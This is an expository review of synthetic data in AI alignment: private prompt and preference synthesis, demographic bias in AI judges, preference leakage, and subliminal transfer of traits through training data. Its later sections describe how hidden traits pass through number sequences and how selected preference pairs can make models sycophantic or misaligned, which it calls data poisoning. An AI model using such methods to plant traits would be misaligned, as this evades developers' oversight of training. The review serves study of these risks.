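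Developers can also request rare cases. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many possible answers. One answer covered only 6% of the possibilities, largely because a single answer can cover only one. Asking for up to 1,000 answers raised coverage above 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

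This works only if the developer thinks of the rare case and the generator can produce accurate examples of it. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe CoDSA, a method that generates extra data for parts of a population that have few real examples. The extra data can improve predictions for those parts, but if the generator is wrong about them, the data will contain the same error.

Alignment data may do worse than health tables in one respect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in reward models to patterns in their training data and concluded that standard preference training can magnify small artifacts. This can happen when β is low, because even a small undeserved advantage in reward will then strongly affect what the model writes.

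### Making users' prompts private

Alignment data that contain sensitive information about users pose the same problem as health data. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) replaced users' prompts with synthetic ones under differential privacy. The source was 180,000 prompts from chatbot conversations between April and August 2023.

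They fine-tuned a language model on these prompts with privacy noise and had it write a million new ones. They sorted the new prompts into 1,000 clusters, counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster, and added noise to the counts. They then selected synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

The noise had a standard deviation of 10, so the typical error was about 6% for an average cluster of 180 real prompts, but as large as the count itself for a cluster of 10. Counts of rare diagnoses in a private health table have the same problem.

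Models trained on synthetic prompts did nearly as well overall as a model trained on real prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the training answers, and GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on public academic tasks. The model trained on real prompts won 68.9% of comparisons, while those trained on synthetic prompts won 65.6% at ε = 2.91 and 67.8% at ε = 5.98. But the test used only 800 real prompts, so a type of request that makes up 0.1% of use would have a 45% chance of not appearing in it.

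### Making people's preferences private

Gao and Yang (2026) introduce DPPrefSyn in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. They believe this three-step method is the first to generate synthetic preference data with differential privacy.

1. It groups the private comparisons. An existing model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. DPPrefSyn subtracts the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, reduces the difference to 20 numbers, and sorts the comparisons into five clusters. Both the reduction and the clustering use privacy noise. Comparisons in the same cluster should reflect similar tastes.
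2. It trains a simple reward model on each cluster, again with noise. If d is the difference between the two embeddings and θ is the cluster's list of weights, the chance that someone in the cluster prefers the first response is sigmoid(θ · d).
3. It builds new pairs from public prompts. A language model writes five responses to each prompt. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses that cluster's reward model to find the best and worst responses. It drops the pair if their scores are too close.

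Gao and Yang tested the method on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it further with DPO. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the fine-tuned model's answers beat the human-preferred responses in the test set.

| Training data | Win rate after imitation | Win rate after DPO |
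|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | 31.98% | 38.72% |
| Real, ε = 2 | 31.53% | 37.02% |
| DPPrefSyn, ε = 2 | 55.21% | 56.48% |

Private synthetic data beat real data, even real data used without privacy protection. Most of the advantage appears in the imitation stage, before the model trains on preference pairs. Gao and Yang attribute it mainly to the quality of the synthetic responses, which LLaMA-7B-chat wrote. On Anthropic-HH, DPO then added only 1.3 points with the synthetic data, compared with 5.5 with the private real data. On a summarisation dataset, DPO added 6 points with synthetic data, so preference pairs can help more than the Anthropic-HH result suggests.

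The choice of generator can determine whether synthetic data outperform real data. Gao and Yang fine-tuned Llama-3-8B at ε = 4 on OpenAssistant, another preference dataset. The model reached 60% with synthetic responses from a Qwen model but only 42% with those from a Llama model, compared with 46% for real data. When they used the same generator for both methods in a further test with Pythia, DPPrefSyn still scored higher, at 11.9% to 9.5%, so some of its advantage comes from the method itself.

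### Why the average does not show that minority preferences survived

DPPrefSyn discards any cluster with fewer than n/(K + 4) comparisons, where n is the size of the private dataset and K is the number of clusters. It needs a minimum size because each person's comparison affects only one cluster's reward model, and the smallest cluster determines the privacy loss. With five clusters, the minimum is one ninth of the data, so on Anthropic-HH the method could discard more than 17,000 comparisons that reflect a distinctive set of preferences. A much smaller group would probably not form its own cluster, and its comparisons would be grouped with others that reflect different preferences.

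Even if a minority's reward model survives, the final model may not be able to use it, because the synthetic pairs do not indicate which cluster's reward model chose the better response. If two clusters prefer opposite responses to the same kind of prompt, the final model is trained on contradictory labels, with no information about which kind of user it is answering.

The win rate wouldn't show this loss. GPT-4o applies its own standard of helpfulness and harmlessness to every answer, with no information about what kind of person is asking. A large gain in general quality can also hide a loss for a small group. If the win rate for 5% of users fell from 50% to zero, the overall figure would drop by only 2.5 points, far less than the 19 points the synthetic data gained over the private real data.

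The reward model's accuracy has the same limitation. In a separate test on Anthropic-HH, Gao and Yang's linear reward model chose the human-preferred response 66% of the time. It would get the same score if it were right 70% of the time for 90% of annotators and 30% of the time for the other 10%.

Gao and Yang's appendices contain no results for individual clusters on real preferences. They include a check with two simulated groups, in which GPT-4 wrote one answer for primary school pupils and another for doctoral students. The clustering separated the groups well, with 93% to 96% of each cluster coming from one group. But the groups were designed to have opposite tastes, and the check used no privacy noise, so it doesn't show that the clustering preserves a small group's preferences at ε = 2.

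The method also can't create new information about people. On OpenAssistant, it can turn 14,167 human comparisons into up to 52,000 synthetic pairs. If a researcher used those pairs to estimate an average preference, the simple correction for synthetic patient data would make the standard error 2.2 times as large as the naive one. Generator errors and privacy noise could increase it further.

### Predictions

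If the causes of failure in health data have similar effects in alignment, the first seven predictions below should hold. The eighth follows from one of the differences.

1. AI judges will represent people least well on disputed questions and for groups whose views differ from the majority's. This would be wrong if judges agreed with people equally well in all these cases, after allowing for how often people agree with one another.
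2. Beyond some point, more labels from the same judge will not bring a model closer to people's preferences. This would be wrong if disagreement with new human labels kept falling as developers added AI labels, without any new human data.
3. A model trained on another model's output will pick up habits that its developer did not intend. This would be wrong if models trained on the output of different generators, with the same prompts and quality checks, showed no differences traceable to the generators.
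4. AI critics will miss more naturally occurring mistakes than mistakes someone has planted. This would be wrong if they found both equally often when the mistakes were equally hard for people to spot.
5. AI-written red-teaming prompts will miss some kinds of attack that people use, even in a very large set. This would be wrong if training on them protected a model against new human attacks as well as training on the same number of human-written prompts.
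6. Average scores will sometimes rise while results for a small group get worse. This would be wrong if studies that reported results by group consistently found that every group improved when the average did.
7. A fixed alignment dataset will become less useful as users' requests and preferences change. This would be wrong if a model trained on an old dataset handled new requests as well as one trained on a recent dataset of the same size and quality.
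8. Synthetic data will do about as well as human data, or better, on tasks where developers can check the answers independently. This would be wrong if models trained on checked synthetic answers did clearly worse on such tasks than models trained on a similar number of human answers.

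## Do AI preference labels stand in for the people they replace?

AI preference labels are a reasonable substitute for human ones when the aim is a model that people like on average, but they represent some groups worse than others. In several recent comparisons, AI judges agreed most closely with white and college-educated annotators. Training on AI labels can then make the answers a minority prefers almost disappear. However, intensive training does this even with accurate human labels, and human labels also contain serious errors.

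### Models trained on AI labels do well on average

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of human and AI labels at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large language model, PaLM 2 L. They then used each to train a copy of the same much smaller model, and asked people to judge the results.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
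|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, which is indistinguishable from a tie. That model was clearly better on harmlessness. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

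The labels themselves matched less well than the trained models did. With the best instructions for each task, the AI judge chose the same response as the human annotator in 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. People labelling the summaries agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, so this comparison favors the judge.

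An AI judge that disagrees with people on three pairs in ten can still train a model as good as one trained on human labels, provided its disagreements don't all favour the same kind of answer. The reward model learns from many pairs at once, so scattered errors largely cancel out, but a consistent bias remains.

### Newer judges pass about half the time

*AltRA-Test* (November 2026) covers far more tasks and newer models, but it examines only the labels, not models trained on them. Omar, Dror and colleagues tested 18 AI judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They measured how well three human labels for each item agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Then they replaced one of the three with the AI judge's label and measured again. They repeated this on random resamples of the data, and a judge passed if they could be confident that disagreement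 had grown by less than 10%.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs with standard instructions, and in 95 with the best instructions for each judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, swapping in Gemini raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while swapping in GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

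AI judges also failed where people mostly agree. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 with the best judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that works for one kind of label will work for another.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence that a judge represents minorities than that it represents the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. This is by design, because the test measures whether a judge preserves what annotators have in common. The team recommends a separate test for each group when the groups matter.

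They ran such tests on DICES-350, in which people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when compared with all the annotators, but three of the four failed when compared with only the Latinx annotators. A smaller pool gives less stable results, so chance may explain some of these failures. Still, the results fit the first prediction, and the task is close to real alignment work. The test also accounts for how often people agree with one another.

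### Whose judgments do AI judges reproduce?

That allowance matters because a judge always agrees less with individuals on disputed questions. If people split 60 to 40, even a judge that always picks the majority view agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that models agreed less with annotators on texts the annotators disagreed about, and much of this drop is unavoidable.

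Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) did this for 23 openly available models, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. Each model assigned a probability to each point on the five-point rating scale. The researchers then calculated how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into that of a group of annotators.

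A judge could match a group's mean rating and still misrepresent the group, so the study did not simply compare averages. For example, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment about abortion laws was, and both groups had the same mean. But the men all chose the second or third point on the scale, whereas two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive".

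Most models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. For models without instruction training, the gap between white and Black annotators equaled moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the scale. For instruction-trained models, the kind that developers use as judges, the gap was about half as large. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closer to college graduates than to people with a high school education or less. The models were almost equally close to men and women.

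Most texts had only about six ratings in total, so the distribution for any one group and text is very rough. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons by equalising the number of annotators and by looking only at each group's most common answer.

Legal judgments show a similar pattern. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what counts as reasonable behaviour and found that the models' answers were closer to those of white, older, more educated and male respondents. Strong differences on individual questions were fairly rare, so the pattern comes from many small differences in the same direction.

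The direction of the bias depends partly on the task. In the 2025 study of contentious topics, models were *less* likely to agree with men about politeness, and the groups they favoured varied from one dataset to another. Within a dataset, different models mostly favoured the same groups, so using several judges from different companies may do little to offset their biases. The findings on race and education are more consistent, but the 2025 study and the one by Occhipinti and colleagues share a source of politeness ratings, so the two studies are not fully independent.

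Most of this evidence concerns ratings of one text at a time. A judge that mispredicts how offensive Black annotators find a comment may well mispredict which of two chatbot replies they would prefer, but none of these studies measured that error by group.

### Can a judge speak for a group it is told to represent?

When Occhipinti and colleagues told AI judges whose view to take by adding a demographic profile to the instructions, the judges' answers moved closer to the real answers of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where it grew worse when a profile combined two characteristics, such as race and gender. Averaged over all groups, the profiles seemed to make little difference to instruction-trained judges, because the gains for some groups offset the losses for others.

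Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found much the same with US survey data. Giving two models a respondent's characteristics did not clearly improve results overall. Results for most questions hardly changed, but distortions were much larger for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

Surveys are a useful test because they record each group's real answers, collected from thousands of people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from the US General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey, using data from 63 countries for the latter. They told the models each respondent's characteristics, such as age, education and, for the US survey, political views. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models closely reproduced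 the overall US distribution, differing from it by 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models got the differences between groups wrong. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Gaps between groups were typically two to four times too large. A company using the models' answers to find the group with the strongest view would have picked the wrong one in half of the US comparisons and in most of the international ones. Larger models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one.

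A smaller study, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), found the opposite error. The design consultancy asked 604 professionals what they would call a certain kind of design work, and asked 120 artificial respondents from a commercial service the same question. "UX" (user experience) was the most popular term in both groups, used by about 70% of people and 84% of artificial respondents. The artificial respondents gave far fewer distinct answers, although a sample a fifth of the size would contain fewer anyway.

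Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article about both studies, reports that 44% of the real product managers used UX terms, compared with 93% of the artificial ones. The artificial panel understated a real difference between professions here. The commercial service also sometimes reworded the question, which may have affected the answers.

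A model can make both errors by giving everyone in a group that group's most common answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, the model's answers will be 100% yes for the first group and 0% for the second, which turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real figures are 90% and 60%, both become 100% and the 30-point gap disappears. UX could be the most common answer among product managers even at 44%, if the rest were split among many other terms.

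This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated group differences when they asked for probabilities. But it shows why a correct overall result doesn't guarantee correct results for each group, and why we can't assume that AI labels make groups look too similar.

### How a 70 to 30 split becomes 95 to 5

The same habit has a further effect once a model trains on the labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a certain kind of question and 30% prefer a detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labels that match these shares give the short answer a lead in reward of

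log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.

Now suppose an AI judge picks the majority's answer 95% of the time. The lead becomes

log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

If the reference model writes both kinds of answer equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^0.85 = 2.3 with the first set of labels and by e^2.94 = 19 with the second. The share of detailed answers is therefore 30% with the first set and 5% with the second, a drop that occurs without any added privacy noise.

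Liu and colleagues explain that the standard formula assumes all annotators share the same preferences, so it treats a 70–30 split as a small difference in quality.

The table adds what users get if the model can't tell which kind of answer each person prefers.

| Labels and training | Short answers | Average user gets preferred answer | User in the minority gets preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
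| Match people, β = 1 | 70% | 58% | 30% |
| AI judge, β = 1 | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| Match people, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 70% | 0.02% |

The AI judge's exaggeration helps the average user but hurts the minority. With accurate labels, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users get the kind of answer they prefer. With the AI judge's labels, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% do, but the minority's chance falls from 30% to 5%. This is the pattern in the sixth prediction, though the arithmetic doesn't show how often it occurs.

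In the last row, which is a control, the labels match people perfectly, but at β = 0.1 the odds are still about 4,800 to 1 against the minority's answer, so it practically disappears. So if a finished model always answers in the same style, that alone is not evidence that AI labels caused it. To isolate the effect of the labels, a developer would have to train two models with the same β, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and count how often each gives the minority's answer.

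Narrowing isn't always a loss. If a question has a correct answer that 70% of people recognise, a model should give it every time. Narrowing does harm when the question is about taste or values, or when the best answer depends on who is asking.

Developers can reduce the judge's part in this by recording its probabilities as well as its choice. If the judge puts 70% on the short answer, training the reward model on that number preserves the 70/30 split. Lee and colleagues trained on such probabilities. The survey experiments also favour this approach. When Chen and colleagues asked models for one answer instead of probabilities, the difference from the real US distribution rose to between 0.056 and 0.090, several times its size with probabilities. But a judge's 70% may only reflect its confidence in its own choice, which need not match the share of people who would agree.

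### Human labels are unreliable too

Human labels are an imperfect standard for measuring AI judges. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They used the datasets PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is.

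One annotator rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to the same request in different words. In PluriHarms, people's ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it may not be typical.

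Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that many comparisons of chatbot responses are easier to answer than such questions, especially when one response is plainly better. The problem is worst for questions about values, where alignment depends most on human judgment.

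These errors don't appear to be random, so they may not cancel out across annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Some of this link may come from the rating scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because removing inconsistent annotators removes many of the more permissive judgments, some of which may be sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The 18.6% figure does show that a "human" verdict can depend heavily on which people a developer counts.

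This may help explain the early Google result on harmlessness. If inconsistent annotators tend to be permissive, a reward model trained on human labels would penalize fewer harmful replies than one trained on a consistent AI judge's labels. Lee and colleagues used different data, so this is only a possibility.

People agree so little on some preferences that a judge has hardly any agreement to reproduce. In the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, human agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 when people chose the better of two generated images, videos or speech clips. An AI judge can pass their test on such data simply because replacing one nearly random label with another changes little. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

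### Noisy labels and biased labels

Random human error and consistent AI error affect training in different ways. Take the 70 to 30 split again, and suppose one human label in five is the opposite of what the person really prefers. The share of labels for the short answer becomes

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to 62%, not 70%. The short answer still stays ahead, but the minority appears larger than it is. The AI judge in the example errs the other way, making the minority look like 5%. In other cases a judge's bias, such as one toward detailed answers or answers in its own style, could put the wrong answer ahead. Patel similarly contrasts the varied judgments of human annotators with AI labels that all carry the same model's biases, which training may amplify.

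The typical error of an estimated share has two parts:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of labels for the short answer and n is the number of labels. More labels shrink only the second part. In the example, the judge's bias is 95 − 70 = 25 percentage points. With a hundred labels its typical error is 25.1 points, and with a million it is 25.0. Four labels from randomly chosen people who report their preferences accurately would have a typical error of √(0.21/4), or 23 points. On this question, four people are worth more than a million AI labels, much as a million synthetic patients can't reveal more about a population than the real patients behind them.

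Agreement with human labels fell when Lee and colleagues had the judge reason through the same comparison several times and averaged its verdicts, even though averaging might be expected to remove careless mistakes. This fits the second prediction, about the limits of adding labels from the same judge, but only partly tests it, because the team added verdicts on the same pairs instead of labeling new ones.

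Changing the judge made a much larger difference, raising agreement with people on summaries from 63% with the smallest version of PaLM 2 to 78% with the largest. A model trained on labels that agreed better with people won significantly more comparisons, although the team tested only two such models.

AI labels can also be better by this formula. If a judge's bias on some question is only 2 points, a developer would need 0.21/0.02² = 525 accurate human labels to do equally well. Few preference datasets have nearly that many labels for one kind of question, and the human labels would have errors too. So the same judge can be better than any affordable human sample on most questions and worse than four people on a few. A developer needs some human labels to find out which questions those are, including labels from the groups most likely to disagree with the judge.

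## What does the generating model pass on to the model trained on its data?

A model trained on another model's output picks up that model's habits along with its knowledge. Most of these habits are visible, such as long answers and stock phrases. AI judges related to the generator tend to reward them, so a developer can mistake them for quality. Some traits can also pass through data that show almost no trace of them, mainly when both models share a base model (the version before alignment training). This supports the third prediction, about unintended habits. There is much less evidence on the seventh prediction, that a fixed dataset becomes less useful over time.

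### Habits that readers can see

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had language models answer the questions in Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. On average, the models' answers were three times as long as the human ones and repeated the same wording more. The models also differed from one another, with DeepSeek-V3's answers over 60% longer than Command R+'s.

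They then fine-tuned two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) on human answers, answers from one Llama model, or answers from four models by different developers. Each fine-tuned model judged pairs of news summaries. In the table, "own" is how much more likely the judge was to choose the original Llama model's summary than other summaries, and "synthetic" is how much more likely it was to choose a model's summary than a person's. Zero means no preference. Ranges cover data from small, medium and large generators.

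| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge, own | 8B judge, synthetic | 70B judge, own | 70B judge, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| One model | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Four models | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.49–0.61 |
| Human | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The judges were most biased before any fine-tuning, so synthetic data didn't create these biases. It removed less of the bias than human data did. The small judge's scores after training on human answers should be read with some caution, since a judge that chose at random would also score zero.

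Not every bias in a judge reaches the trained model. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. If the developer shuffles the order, the bias only adds random errors to the labels. If one generator's answers always come first, the labels favour that generator 60 to 40, and the trained model learns that generator's style.

Some habits are very specific. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes three stories that a model had to begin with the words "Without a goodbye". All three are about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced another stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's alignment data.

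### When the judge is related to the generator

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acting as judges favour models trained on their output. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each one's answers to produce three "student" models. The three generators then judged the students against one another.

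The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges. If the average is 50%, a score of 24% means the student wins 62% of the time under the related judge and 38% under the other. The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
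| Same family, similar versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, possibly because the two models have similar preferences. The score can't detect a bias that both judges share.

A comparison with human labels shows that a judge can wrongly favour a related model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers from student models trained on its output. GPT-4 often chose its student's answer when people preferred the other one, and errors in the student's favour were 17.8 percentage points more common than errors against it. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

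The judges were generally no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. They seem to respond to style without identifying its source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. (This test used a newer Gemini judge, so its starting score differs from the one in the table.)

Ordinary software could easily detect the generators' habits in the students' answers. A small text classifier was right 82% of the time about which of the three students had written an answer, compared with 33% for guessing. The students had learned from the same prompts, so this is close to the test described in the third prediction.

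The generating model passed on much less through its labels than through its text. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the average leakage score was 5.2%. A developer who uses an AI judge to choose between answers from other sources should therefore see less of this bias, although this was a single experiment with one student model.

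### Traits hidden in number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on traits through data unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student" from the same base model on these outputs, leaving out the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

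In the replication by Feng and colleagues, a student trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 87% of the time. This student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank, here one, limits how many independent changes it can make. Training all the weights instead produced a student that named the cat only 3% of the time.

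Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ in its weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

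ηJᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points in the teacher's direction:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves toward that change whenever the trait affects the numbers at all. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

The original teachers were often only given an instruction, and their weights were not changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such an instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce it. The shift's effect on unrelated text is partly specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

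### How much depends on a shared base model

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training histories are public. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain in probability among successful runs only.

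| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without one. The first four rows come from models with only 160 million parameters, so their exact figures may not apply to large models.

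In a much larger model, the transfer of a useful skill also depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions after the teacher had learned to count letters. In the most effective set-up, a student with the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with about 27% for a control student trained on the original model's answers. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, no better than its own control, even though direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%.

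Developers often work under conditions where transfer is strongest. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model trains on its own revised answers. A company may also use one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base model.

### Why earlier results disagreed

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect was fragile. It peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals, but in only 1% with a different prompt.

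Feng and colleagues overturned part of this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, which put the lowest ranks at a disadvantage. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 500,000 sequences, even a student that could change all its weights acquired the trait. At high ranks, repeating 10,000 sequences for 40 rounds was much less effective than training on a larger number of distinct sequences.

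Extra synthetic patients add no information about the real population, but here extra synthetic data passed on more of the generator's traits.

Regularisation, which constrains how a model changes during training, also strengthened the effect. Developers often use it to prevent unwanted side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that acquiring a liking for cats is a simple change that helps the student fit the teacher's numbers, so the student is more likely to make it when regularisation makes more complicated changes harder.

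van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the original result but found large differences between models and traits. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, a Qwen student named Trump as its favourite politician 78% of the time, up from 0.06% for the control. A Ministral student hardly changed in any of the tests. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher loved.

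Inspecting the data may not reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Hidden traits in ordinary preference pairs

A related method needs no specially written data. It selects pairs from an existing preference dataset by asking how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", would raise a model's preference for the chosen response a over the rejected response b. For a prompt x, the score is

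w = [log P(a | x, s) − log P(b | x, s)] − [log P(a | x) − log P(b | x)].

The developer keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Each pair may look harmless, but together they favour responses that fit the instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in a public dataset. Depending on the instruction, DPO training on these pairs made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did.

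These researchers showed that a trait can spread to models with a different base when the data consist of ordinary language. They selected the pairs on purpose, so the result shows that data poisoning is possible, but not how often ordinary filtering would have the same effect by accident.

In DPO, a low β can turn a small undeserved reward into a strong habit. But when Feng and colleagues trained on selected pairs, the hidden preference barely appeared at a β of 0.02 and grew stronger as β rose from 0.04 to 0.16. A developer therefore can't rely on one β setting to suppress both kinds of artifact.

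Whether an artifact matters depends on what it affects, as with the female husbands in synthetic census data.

| Route | Mostly harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Visible style | A favourite character name | A judge that undervalues human writing |
| Related judge and generator | A similar tone in both models' answers | A developer releases the worse of two models because the judge prefers its style |
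| Hidden signal | A favourite animal | Sycophancy or a strong political preference |

### Which training stage sets a model's views

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models first learned to imitate answers from either the WildChat or the Alpaca dataset, then trained on preference pairs.

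Training a small Llama model to imitate WildChat's answers raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Among the relevant training examples, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the Llama model probably inherited some of that caution. But the two datasets also contain different prompts, so the generator may not explain the whole difference.

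Preference training usually had less effect. With DPO, no shift exceeded 13 points on abortion, immigration or climate change. But another method, SimPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in calling the shifts minimal.

Standard preference pairs usually contain two answers with similar views, so training on them does little to shift the model's views. The researchers also built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. When they labelled the opposing answers as better, the model shifted only partway toward opposition. They attribute this to DPO's reference model, which rarely gave opposing answers.

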